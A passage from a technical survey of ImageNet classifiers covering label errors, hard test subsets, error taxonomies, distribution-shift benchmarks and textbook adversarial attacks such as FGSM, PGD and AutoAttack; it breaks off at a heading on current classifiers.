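With the corrected labels, EVA-02's total rose by only 24, the net result of larger changes in both directions. It gained credit for about 1,396 photographs on which the original label was wrong and its own answer was right. It must therefore have lost credit for at least 1,372 others, on which its answer had matched the wrong original label. GPT-5.4 gained much more than it lost.

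One possible reason is that EVA-02 learned to reproduce mistakes in the labels. ImageNet's training labels came from the same search queries and the same kind of yes-or-no task as the validation labels, so they contain similar mistakes. WordNet defines "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but OpenCLIP classified 23.8% of the training photographs in this class as tigers, which *Flaws of ImageNet* treats as a fair estimate of how many show tigers. A network trained on these photographs learns to label some tigers "tiger cat", and that answer counts as correct on validation images with the same mistake.

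Beyer and colleagues tested whether classifiers learn which label a picture is likely to have when several are valid. They calculated how well a classifier would do if it recognised every object but picked one of the valid labels at random. For "desktop computer", it would match the original label only 29.9% of the time, because most of the photographs also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. The Noisy Student classifier matched it 71.1% of the time. Across 253 classes with ambiguous labels, the best classifiers did better overall than random choice among the valid labels, so they must have picked up clues about which object the label would name. Some of these clues may be sensible, such as which object is most prominent, but using them raises accuracy without improving object recognition.

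A classifier trained on ImageNet, such as EfficientNetV2, has seen the duplicate photographs with a different label. EfficientNetV2 and OpenCLIP have similar overall accuracies, at 85.56% and 84.61%. But the changes in accuracy after *Flaws of ImageNet* removed the 797 duplicates imply that EfficientNetV2 had matched the validation label on only about 27% of them, and OpenCLIP on about 44%. EfficientNetV2's training on the other labels is a likely reason for the gap.

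The alternative explanation is that photographs with wrong labels are hard to classify. A picture that misled the original workers, such as one of a distant snake or a blurry mink, may mislead a network for the same reason. Chat models do perform worse on these pictures. GPT-5.4 names a valid class on about 81% of the photographs whose original label is right, but on only 44% of those whose original label is wrong.

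Kisel and colleagues provide data for separating the two explanations in their study of chat models, which used an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, mostly without the difficult wild animals. It includes 2,972 photographs with at least one valid class and a wrong original label. Their published accuracies imply the following split of first guesses:

| First guess | EVA-02 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
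| The original label, which is wrong | about 1,800 (61%) | about 1,130 (38%) |
| A class that is present | about 840 (28%) | about 1,130 (38%) |
| Some other class | about 330 (11%) | about 710 (24%) |

EVA-02 ranked first of 13 models overall but twelfth on the photographs with a single valid class and a wrong original label. InternVL3.5, a chat model that ranked eleventh overall, ranked first on them. Learned habits explain this reversal well, but difficulty alone does not, because the better classifier should still do better on hard pictures.

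GPT-4o also repeated the wrong label in 38% of cases, so training on ImageNet does not explain the whole effect. Some original labels name a class that looks very similar to the right one. Others may have been correct, and the relabelling wrong. When annotators re-examined disputed photographs from this set, they adopted GPT-4o's answer, alone or alongside their own, in about half of the cases. Suggestions from models may also have biased annotators toward the answers that such models tend to give, as Volkov and colleagues acknowledge for ReImageNet.

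Both explanations are therefore partly right. Difficulty and doubtful corrections help explain why every model does badly on these photographs, with accuracies between about 30% and 46% in ReImageNet. Patterns learned from the original labels best explain why EVA-02 does worse on these photographs than chat models that it easily beats elsewhere. Correcting the labels raised EVA-02's overall score by only 0.05 points because wrong labels had helped it about as often as they had hurt it.

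### Photographs that every classifier gets wrong

Faulty labels also affect tests that are meant to be hard. When models do well on a test, researchers often build a harder one from the pictures that models still get wrong. These include mislabeled pictures as well as difficult ones, because a classifier that correctly identifies a mislabeled picture is marked wrong.

Guo measured this effect by running such selections on the validation set and checking the results against ReImageNet. In the strictest test, all 66 classifiers trained with ImageNet's labels were marked wrong on 1,892 photographs. ReImageNet has a definite annotation for 1,833 of these, and 61% of those have a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% of all photographs with a definite annotation. The share is 69% with ReaL's labels. Another 26% of the 1,833 photographs have a correct label but show several labelled objects.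 Only 204 photographs, or 11%, are the kind that a hard test is supposed to find, with a correct label, a single labelled object and no classifier that named a class in the picture.

The share of wrong labels rises because classifiers remove correctly labelled photographs much faster than wrongly labelled ones. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c the share of wrongly labelled photographs that survive the selection, and f the share of all photographs that survive. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then

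θ = πc / f

All 66 classifiers disagreed with the original label on about 21% of the wrongly labelled photographs, but on only 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. On the other 79% of wrongly labelled photographs, at least one classifier gave the wrong original label. Wrongly labelled photographs make up 11.1% of the whole set, and photographs on which all 66 classifiers disagreed with the label make up 3.75% (f). Among the latter, the share with wrong labels is θ = 0.111 × 0.207 / 0.0375, or about 61%.

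Stricter selections contain a larger share of wrong labels. Among the photographs that a single ResNet-50 gets wrong, 28% have a wrong label, and this share rises by a factor of roughly 1.4 each time the number of remaining photographs halves. Wrong labels also account for more of the mistakes that better classifiers make. On the original test, they account for 18% of AlexNet's mistakes and 42% of those made by the most accurate of the 66 classifiers. In an expert review, *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) judged that about half of the top models' remaining mistakes were not real mistakes.

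Because failure is a good sign of a wrong label, classifiers could be used to clean the test. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, flagged photographs on which two strong classifiers both disagreed with the label. After this cleaning, the accuracy of two combined EVA-02 models rose from 90.1% to 96.3%. Hao and colleagues conclude that the test is nearly saturated, but the gain is hard to interpret. Strong classifiers often fail on the same pictures, so cleaning out those that two of them get wrong makes the test easier for a third, even where the labels were right. Human checkers confirmed only about two thirds of the 994 flags that an older method had not raised.

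ImageNet-Hard is a published test built from pictures that CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, failed to classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half of its 10,980 images come from ImageNet. Guo matched 5,464 of these to photographs with a definite annotation in ReImageNet and found that none of the test's accepted answers was correct for 32% of them.

The best model's accuracy on these pictures rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when Guo also accepted ReImageNet's classes, but this scoring still gave credit for the wrong original labels. Guo then left out pictures with no valid class and accepted only classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found. The same model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because, as with EVA-02, it lost credit for wrong labels it had repeated. The ranking of models barely changed, and none of the top ten moved by more than two places. ImageNet-Hard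 therefore remains useful for comparing models, but its error rate is a poor measure of how often they fail to recognise an object.

The extent of this problem varies between tests of this kind. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear pictures of a single object from web pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. One annotator who labelled a sample for Guo found wrong labels on about 10% of the pictures they could judge, close to the share in ImageNet itself. This estimate is rough because the annotator found 30% of the sample too unclear to judge.

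Guo recommends selecting the photographs that most classifiers get wrong, then checking their labels before calling the remaining ones hard. Guo tested this on 5,735 validation photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had got wrong. Only 444 had a correct label and a single labelled object according to both ReaL and ReImageNet. A separate group of 36 models averaged 22% accuracy on all 5,735 photographs and still only 44% on the 444.

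## Errors that come from the models

On photographs whose original label is right, EVA-02's top prediction is wrong about 3% of the time, judged by ReImageNet's labels. Expert reviews of other classifiers suggest that most of these mistakes are probably confusions between similar classes. Most of the rest come from misleading surroundings, unusual-looking objects and things that have no class of their own.

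### What expert reviewers found

Vasudevan and colleagues examined such mistakes one by one. They tested ViT-3B, a classifier with three billion weights and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%, on about 20,000 validation photographs that Shankar and colleagues had relabelled. When any valid label counted as correct, ViT-3B was 96.3% accurate and made 676 apparent mistakes.

A panel of five reviewers judged them. All five voted on the 221 cases in which no earlier model had made the same guess, and they discussed every photograph on which they disagreed. Sometimes a single reviewer had noticed something that changed the outcome. In one case, ViT-3B had answered "taxi" for a car whose only obvious sign of being one was its yellow colour. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, looked up taxis in that city and found the same car model and style of licence plate.

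The panel did not count 298 of the 676 guesses (44%) as mistakes, because the guess was right or debatable or the label was faulty. It sorted the other 378 into four categories. It then did the same for Greedy Soups, a classifier with a top-1 accuracy of 90.9%, which made 249 mistakes.

| Category | Example | ViT-3B | Greedy Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar class | a wall clock classified as "sundial" | 64.0% | 69.1% |
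| Similar class, but the object is not on the list | a chinchilla classified as "hamster" | 14.3% | 10.4% |
| Spurious cue | a desk with a mouse and monitor classified as "desktop computer" | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| Unusual instance | an odd-looking stove classified as "hamper" | 7.9% | 7.6% |

The reviewers also graded each mistake as major or minor. A major mistake is one that a person who knows the class definitions would find obviously wrong, such as labeling pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". Calling a kuvasz a Great Pyrenees is a minor mistake, since both are large white dogs. About 41% of ViT-3B's mistakes were major (roughly 154 photographs, or 0.8% of those tested), as were 36% of Greedy Soups' (roughly 89 photographs, or 0.4%).

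These figures are probably too low. The panel reviewed only photographs where a classifier's prediction differed from the label, so it never saw those where the classifier predicted the same wrong label.

To test models on major mistakes alone, Vasudevan and colleagues ran three more models on the photographs on which ViT-3B had made major mistakes. They kept the 68 on which at least three of the four models made a major mistake, and called the set ImageNet-M. Over half of these (36) involve similar classes. ViT-3B gets none right, because the set contains only photographs that it got wrong, while a fine-tuned version of CoCa, which was not used in the selection, got 42. Most older networks, back to AlexNet, got between 10 and 25, although they are far less accurate overall. Because the photographs were selected using the four models' mistakes, scores on the set are a poor guide to how those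 models compare with others. Small differences in score are also uninformative with only 68 photographs, and Vasudevan and colleagues advise looking at the mistakes themselves.

### Sorting mistakes automatically

Reviewing every mistake by hand is practical only for very accurate classifiers, which make few. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program to do the sorting and applied it to 962 models. The program tries six explanations for each wrong guess, starting with the least serious, and stops at the first that fits:

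1. **Overlapping classes.** The guess means the same as the label or includes it, such as "tusker" for an African elephant.
2. **Missing label.** The guess names another object in the picture, according to Shankar and colleagues' labels with Vasudevan and colleagues' corrections.
3. **Similar class.** The guess and a valid label are in the same group of classes that an untrained person could confuse, such as "cornet" and "French horn". Peychev and colleagues drew up 161 of these groups.
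4. **Object not on the list.** The program finds the ten most similar training photographs and checks whether any of them belongs to the same group as the guess. If so, CLIP chooses the best name for the object from a list of WordNet terms. The explanation fits if that name is not an ImageNet class. One photograph labelled "coral reef" shows blue-cheeked butterflyfish, which have no class, and the guess was a similar fish, "rock beauty".
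5. **Unusual instance.** Vasudevan and colleagues' panel had marked the photograph as an unusual example of its class.
6. **Spurious cue.** The guess and a valid label appear together in at least two other photographs. In one example, a picture of a ski mask in the Alps led to the guess "ski", although it shows no skis.

The classifier is not at fault when either of the first two explanations applies. Guesses that fit none of the six explanations are unexplained failures, which Peychev and colleagues consider the most severe.

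As classifiers become more accurate, unexplained failures make up a smaller share of their mistakes. For man-made objects, this share falls about three times as fast above roughly 80% top-1 accuracy as below it. For animals and other organisms, it falls more steadily. More accurate classifiers therefore make milder mistakes as well as fewer of them, so top-1 accuracy understates their progress.

The program categorizes confusions between similar classes more reliably than mistakes caused by spurious cues, such as an object's surroundings. It left 62 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes unexplained, and its category matched the expert panel's for 231 of the other 316, or 73%. The categories matched for 192 of the 242 confusions between similar classes, but for only 7 of the 52 mistakes that the panel attributed to spurious cues.

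### Classes that look alike

Confusions between similar classes account for up to 88% of a model's mistakes on organisms and up to 50% on man-made objects, according to Peychev and colleagues. Some of these classes are hard for anyone to tell apart. Volkov and colleagues changed one image's label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder". These two desert snakes independently evolved to look nearly identical. The researchers confirmed the change by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which helped because sidewinders live in North America and the vipers in North Africa. A classifier has only the pixels, which may not always be enough to distinguish such similar classes.

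Vasudevan and colleagues found that most of the confused pairs occurred only once or twice among ViT-3B's mistakes, so more photographs of a few difficult classes would not solve the problem. Their grades also measure how obvious a mistake is to a person, not how much harm it could do. For example, confusing two kinds of mushroom could be graded as minor but lead someone to eat a poisonous one.

### Backgrounds and neighbouring objects

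Oxen often stand in green pastures, so a network that learns to associate pasture with "ox" will usually be right. But the same association can lead it to label an empty field "ox."

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy 326 models lose when the background comes from a picture of another class. A score of 1 means the background makes no difference. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, scored 0.93, and a mid-sized version of EVA-02 scored 0.97. Backgrounds therefore still affect good classifiers, but only slightly on this test.

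Volkov and colleagues removed the surroundings by cropping each photograph tightly around each labelled object, which gave 96,051 crops. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole photographs to 58.0% on the crops, while the chat model Gemma 4's fell less, from 75.4% to 59.7%. Missing context may explain these drops, but other possible reasons are that many of the crops are tiny and that classifiers like EVA-02 learn from whole photographs.

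Volkov and colleagues then expanded the crops as far as they could without including another labelled object. EVA-02 reached 77.8% on these expanded crops, still 13.6 points below its accuracy on whole photographs. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, since a whole photograph can have several right answers and a crop usually has only one.

### Unusual objects, toys and drawings

Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, recorded how each of the 50,000 validation photographs differs from typical pictures of its class. For each class, the typical pictures were the three that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest probability. An annotator compared each photograph with these three, ticked any of 16 differences, such as pose, size or lighting, and described them in words. The team used the description to choose one main difference per photograph. They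 then calculated, for each difference:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on photographs with that main difference) / (1 − overall accuracy)

A vision transformer with a top-1 accuracy of 84% was wrong 2.02 to 2.11 times as often as it was on average when the object in the photograph had an unusual texture, was blocked by another object, or was an unusual subtype, such as a different breed. It therefore got about a third of such photographs wrong, against 16% overall.

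Photographs that differ from typical ones mainly in pose were among the easiest to classify. This does not show that classifiers can handle any pose, because people tend to photograph objects in ordinary positions. Also, about 80% of the photographs differ from typical ones in pose, so pose tends to be the main difference when nothing else is very unusual.

Some of the high ratios probably come from faulty labels. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked the original labels against newer ones and found that the original labels and the best models were least accurate on the same kinds of photograph.

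ReImageNet marks some other unusual cases, including toys, drawings and objects that a viewer can identify only by reading text. The table shows accuracy on photographs with a single valid class, using ReImageNet's labels.

| Photographs | Number | EVA-02 | EfficientNetV2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with one valid class | 31,448 | 91.5% | 88.8% | 77.9% |
| Toys, drawings and other depictions | 410 | 87.3% | 79.0% | 75.6% |
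| Identifiable only by reading text | 284 | 95.4% | 82.0% | 87.3% |
| Reflections | 228 | 93.0% | 91.2% | 75.4% |

All ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested were less accurate on depictions. EfficientNetV2's accuracy fell by 9.8 points, which is much too large a drop to be chance. GPT-5.4's fell by 2.3 points, which could be chance because its standard error on 410 photographs is about 2 points. Text in the picture helped models trained on images and language together, which can use the words as a clue, but it made EfficientNetV2 less accurate.

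### Which object to name

A classifier can recognise one object in a photograph and misclassify a more prominent one. Volkov and colleagues found that in about 10% of cases, models misclassified a crop of the largest object but correctly classified a crop of a smaller one. EVA-02 correctly classified 80.6% of the largest crops, and at least one crop in 92.2% of photographs. Part of the difference is chance, since a model has five opportunities to be right on a photograph with five crops.

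These results suggest that the largest object in a photograph is often not the one a classifier will recognise. Many testers crop each photograph to its centre, which could remove the object the classifier would have named.

### New photographs from the same source

All these measurements use photographs that researchers have tested classifiers on for over a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection procedure to create ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They chose pictures uploaded to Flickr, a photo-sharing website, in a similar period to the originals, and had Mechanical Turk workers check them using the original instructions.

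Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best classifier's top-1 accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and its top-5 accuracy from 96% to 90%. A sample of 10,000 has a margin of error of about one point, so chance cannot explain this. Another possibility was that years of testing had fitted the classifiers to the old photographs. In that case the newest classifiers should have lost the most, but they generally lost slightly less than older ones. Their top-1 accuracies on the two sets followed a straight line:

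new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the original ImageNet photographs came with a gain of 1.11 points on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. If this linear relationship still holds for a classifier with 91% accuracy on the original photographs, its accuracy on ImageNetV2 would be about 81%.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, although they had tried to match them to the old ones by selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that a picture showed the class. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching. About ten workers saw each picture, so its measured frequency depended partly on chance. Unfiltered Flickr pictures show their class less clearly on average than ImageNet's, so a high measured frequency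 is more likely to be due to chance for a Flickr picture.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the apparent failure to generalise therefore came from the choice of photographs. Vasudevan and colleagues also found similar kinds of mistakes on the new photographs when they reviewed 100 of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2. They judged 47 of the guesses correct, close to the share on the original photographs.

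### Objects in unusual positions

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) changes the photographs much more. Workers were asked to photograph household objects at home. An app randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, so a worker might have to photograph a chair lying on its side in a bathroom. After checking, the set had 50,000 photographs of 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet.

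On the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, networks from AlexNet to the best of 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than they did on ImageNet. ResNet-152 got 29% right, while seven people averaged around 95% in a preliminary test. The gap between the best and worst conditions was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles. Using only the easiest conditions recovered most of the lost accuracy. ObjectNet provides stronger evidence about pose and background than ImageNet-X does, because its collection app assigned them at random.

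Finding the object is part of the difficulty. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports that accuracy rose by roughly 20 to 30 points when the networks were given only the part of the picture that contained the object. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%. Even then, accuracy remained far below that on ImageNet.

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 web photographs from 200 classes, selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. That network's accuracy on the set is therefore close to zero, and its drop in accuracy does not measure how often such pictures occur. The set is more useful for testing whether later models still fail on them.

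### Labels in the newer test sets

These test sets have faulty labels too. Volkov and colleagues took the photographs on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, a model that matches images with text, gave the same answer. They measured how often that answer was wrong on ImageNet under the corrected labels, and how often it differed from the listed class in each newer set. They attributed the newer sets' higher rates to faulty labels. The last column is derived from their figures.

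| Test set | Photographs | Same answer from both models | Answer differs from the listed class | Estimated faulty labels | Both models match the listed class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 6,801 | 11.15% | 436 | 60% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 3,541 | 14.80% | 433 | 40% |
| ObjectNet (shared classes) | 18,574 | 11,916 | 8.96% | 436 | 58% |

Volkov and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, which assumes that two models are no more likely to make the same mistake on the newer sets than on ImageNet. That assumption is doubtful for ImageNet-A and ObjectNet because their pictures are harder. But Guo's hand-checked sample of ImageNet-A suggested that about 10% of its labels are faulty, which is even higher than the estimate from Volkov and colleagues.

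The last column gives a minimum accuracy for each model, because each may also correctly classify images that the other gets wrong. Each model therefore matches the listed class on at least 58% of the ObjectNet photographs, twice ResNet-152's 29%, and on at least 40% of ImageNet-A.

### Blur, noise and bad weather

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, contains the original validation photographs with artificial damage at five levels of severity. The damage includes noise, blur, simulated weather and digital faults such as heavy compression. Unlike an attacker's changes, this damage is added without regard to the classifier, but mistakes on noisy pictures are closely related to adversarial images.

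Hesse and colleagues report how much of its ordinary accuracy each model keeps on these pictures. ResNet-50 keeps 51% and the mid-sized EVA-02 keeps 81%. Multiplying these shares by the models' accuracies on undamaged photographs gives accuracies of about 39% and 71% on the damaged ones, so even EVA-02 misclassifies almost three in ten. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that an effect like looking through frosted glass reduces a large CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy by 9.4%.

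### Do more data and larger models remove these errors?

Larger training sets generally help. Hesse and colleagues compared 16 transformers trained on the usual 1.28 million photographs with the same designs trained on a larger version of ImageNet. The larger set raised average accuracy from 81% to 84%. The transformers also kept more of their accuracy on damaged photographs (75%, up from 69%) and on sketches, art and other unfamiliar styles (69%, up from 61%). Fourteen convolutional networks, an older design, gained less on damaged photographs and nothing on unfamiliar styles.

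Peychev and colleagues found that, among equally accurate models, those trained on more data make fewer unexplained failures, while model size makes little difference. Vasudevan and colleagues found no significant difference between ViT-3B and Greedy Soups in the share of mistakes that were major. But the models made only 378 and 249 mistakes, so the 5-point difference has a standard error of about 4 points, and the comparison could easily have missed a real improvement.

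However, the same kinds of photograph remain hard. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues studied 2,200 models and found similar error ratios whatever the design or the amount of training data. More data raised accuracy on every kind of photograph, and the best models had nearly closed the gap for some, such as objects partly hidden by a person. Training methods meant to make models more robust did not noticeably help. Altering the training photographs sometimes reduced errors on one kind of photograph but increased them on another. For example, random colour changes made a ResNet-50 better at dark pictures and worse at unusual poses.

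Better scores may also mean that the models were trained on images like those in the test. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that huge web collections already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, like those in ImageNet-C. If a model was trained on such a collection, a high ImageNet-C score is weak evidence that it could cope with new kinds of distortion. They therefore designed six distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and applied them to ImageNet photographs. The models' scores were much lower and more varied than on ImageNet-C.

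Even on these distortions, the best models matched or outperformed the best of 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. This suggests that the gains come from more than familiarity with the test. But the pictures belonged to only 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "snake", so the comparison does not test how well models tell similar ImageNet classes apart, and most of the remaining mistakes on ImageNet are confusions between similar classes.

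## How adversarial images are made and how far accuracy falls

An attacker who knows a classifier's weights can make adversarial images by adjusting an image's colour values with the same kind of calculation that adjusted the weights during training. The usual limit on the change to each colour value is 4/255 of the full range. Within that limit, such attacks reduce accuracy to below 10% for nearly every ImageNet classifier that wasn't specially trained to resist them. Attacks that work without the weights are less reliable or easier to notice.

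### One step along the gradient

Training relies on backpropagation, which calculates how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The same procedure can calculate how fast the loss changes with each of the 150,528 colour values in an image. These rates, g₁, g₂ and so on, make up the gradient. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the changes:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … 

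The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and +ε. Each term depends on a different colour value, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε. If it is negative, the best choice is −ε. The adversarial image is therefore

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

where sign replaces each rate with +1, −1 or 0. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. It needs only one backpropagation per image. Under the straight-line approximation, it raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …).

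The size of each gᵢ does not affect the step because the ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each colour value separately. An ℓ2 norm limits the combined change to all the values, so the best step is ε · g/‖g‖₂, which changes values more where the gradient is larger.

For a targeted attack, the attacker calculates the loss for the desired class t and changes the image to lower it, giving x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t)). A single step seldom produces the desired class. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested this attack on 18 ImageNet classifiers with randomly chosen target classes. It succeeded less than 3% of the time at every ε tested, and larger values of ε made it less successful. The straight-line approximation of the loss holds only close to the original image, and a full step of ε can go well beyond that.

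### Many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues extended the method by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. The attack works as follows:

1. Take an image x, its class y, a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps N. Start from x₀ = x, or from a random image within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient at the current image xₜ and move to xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)).
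3. Clip the result. Any colour value more than ε from its original goes back to the nearest permitted value, and so does any value below 0 or above 1. This gives xₜ₊₁.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until N steps are complete, or stop earlier if the classifier already answers wrongly.

Researchers call this projected gradient descent, or PGD. "Projected" refers to the clipping, which finds the nearest permitted image. The attack increases the loss by performing gradient descent on its negative.

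Kurakin and colleagues changed each color value by 1 per step on a scale of 0 to 255, taking five steps for a budget of 4 and 20 steps for a budget of 16. With a budget of 4, a red value of 120 could rise to 124 in four steps, and clipping would hold it there on the fifth. If the gradient changed sign after two steps, the value would start to fall again. FGSM can only move the value to 116 or 124, while PGD can also end at any whole number between them, so its perturbations are finer and reduce accuracy more.

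An ImageNet attack that only raises the loss for the correct class often produces an unremarkable error, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also tried a targeted attack toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which might be "aeroplane" for a photograph of a dog.

### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to how well a classifier resists attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies the fixed step size as one cause. The loss usually levels off after a few steps, so running the attack longer does little to correct a poorly chosen step size.

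The cross-entropy loss is another cause. Its gradient is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

where z stands for a score and p for a probability, as before. If the classifier gives the right class a probability extremely close to 1, then 1 − p_y and every other pᵢ are close to zero. The computer may round the whole gradient to zero, and the attack then has no direction to move in. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing a single answer.

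Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a published defence for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Nearly all the entries in its gradient were zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant made the attack work much better without changing which class the classifier chose for any image.

They proposed a loss that such rescaling does not affect, the difference of logits ratio (a logit is a score before softmax):

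DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the right class scores 9 and the next two score 7 and 5, the loss is −(9 − 7)/(9 − 5) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5. The loss becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest score.

Croce and Hein also automated the step size. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if it has stopped finding better images, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far. They compared the attacks on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. The most effective standard version of PGD, which used cross-entropy, reduced average accuracy to 54.84%, and Auto-PGD with the new loss reduced it to 48.53%.

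AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two existing attacks:

| Attack | Method | Needs the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 100 steps away from the right class | yes |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes | yes |
| FAB | searches for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | yes |
| Square Attack | up to 5,000 trial changes, judged only by the classifier's output | no |

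An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. Robust accuracy is therefore never higher than the lowest accuracy under any single attack, and it is lower if different attacks succeed on different images. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it can fool a classifier whose gradient is zero or misleading.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten points lower for 13 models. AutoAttack also requires no tuning by the tester, so results from different laboratories are easier to compare. These advantages help explain why it became the usual test and is the basis of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models.

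Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest attack, and it does not adapt to a particular defence. Hesse and colleagues also cite criticism that its adversarial images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Easy detection matters if a system has a detector, but it does not make the classifier's own answer more reliable.

### What it takes to break top-5 accuracy

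An attack can make the top prediction wrong and still leave the right class in the top five. Suppose the right class scores 6.5 after an attack and the five highest wrong classes score 10, 8, 7, 6 and 5. The top prediction is wrong, but the right class ranks fourth. A top-5 error requires at least five wrong classes to score higher than the right one.

An attacker can aim for this directly by changing the objective. A common objective for changing the first guess is the gap between the highest wrong score and the right one:

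M₁ = z₍₁₎ − z_y

Here z₍₁₎ is the highest score among the wrong classes, z₍₂₎ the second highest, and so on. For a top-k attack, the objective becomes

Mₖ = z₍ₖ₎ − z_y

which is positive exactly when the right class is outside the top k. In the example, M₁ = 10 − 6.5 = 3.5, so the top-1 attack has succeeded. But M₅ = 5 − 6.5 = −1.5, so the top-5 attack still has to close a gap of 1.5 points. The steps and the clipping stay the same as in PGD, with M₅ in place of the loss.

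One difficulty is that the class in fifth place can change from step to step. The attacker can instead maximise a sum over the five leading wrong classes:

Σ min(z₍ⱼ₎ − z_y, 0), for j = 1 to 5

A wrong class that already scores higher than the right one adds zero to the attack's objective, so the attack focuses on the wrong classes that still score lower. To control the whole top-five list, an attacker can choose a set T of five wrong classes and maximise the amount by which the lowest score in T exceeds the highest score outside it.

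Every top-5 error is also a top-1 error, but not the reverse. Against an ideal attack, top-5 accuracy therefore can't be lower than top-1 accuracy at the same budget.

Attacks with ordinary objectives can also greatly reduce top-5 accuracy, especially if they take many steps. Even after a wrong class has nearly all the probability, the cross-entropy gradient keeps pushing the right class's score down. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests on samples of 102 images, with a budget of 16, FGSM left 36.3% top-1 accuracy and 58.8% top-5 accuracy. The iterative attack left 28.4% top-1 and 31.4% top-5. The attack aimed at the least likely class left only 1.0% on both measures. It lowers the other classes' scores in proportion to their probabilities, so at first it pushes hardest against the right class.

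### Early results on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a leading network of 2015, on all 50,000 validation images. FGSM halved top-1 accuracy and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40% even at their smallest budget, 2 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy changed little more as the budget rose to 32, then declined slowly to almost zero at 128, where the noise made the pictures unrecognisable to people too. The attack aimed at the least likely class caused errors on most images even at fairly small budgets, so the weakness of FGSM explains much of the accuracy that remained under it.

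FGSM increased the error of some other networks more. A chapter in Sen and Mayer's *Information Security and Privacy in the Digital World* (2023) tests it on three networks, apparently with a sample of 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The chapter equates a noise level of 0.02 with a change of about 1 on the scale of 0 to 255. The table shows each network's highest error across noise levels from 0.01 to 0.10.

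| Network | Top-1 error, unaltered | Top-1 error, FGSM | Top-5 error, unaltered | Top-5 error, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 19.10% | 97.00% | 4.30% | 77.68% |
| GoogLeNet | 25.26% | 95.46% | 7.74% | 79.24% |
| DenseNet-161 | 15.10% | 94.42% | 2.30% | 66.94% |

At a noise level of 0.02, ResNet-34's top-1 error was already 93.56% and its top-5 error was 60.54%. The right class often stayed in the top five, as expected for an attack that targets only the first guess.

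### Results on current classifiers

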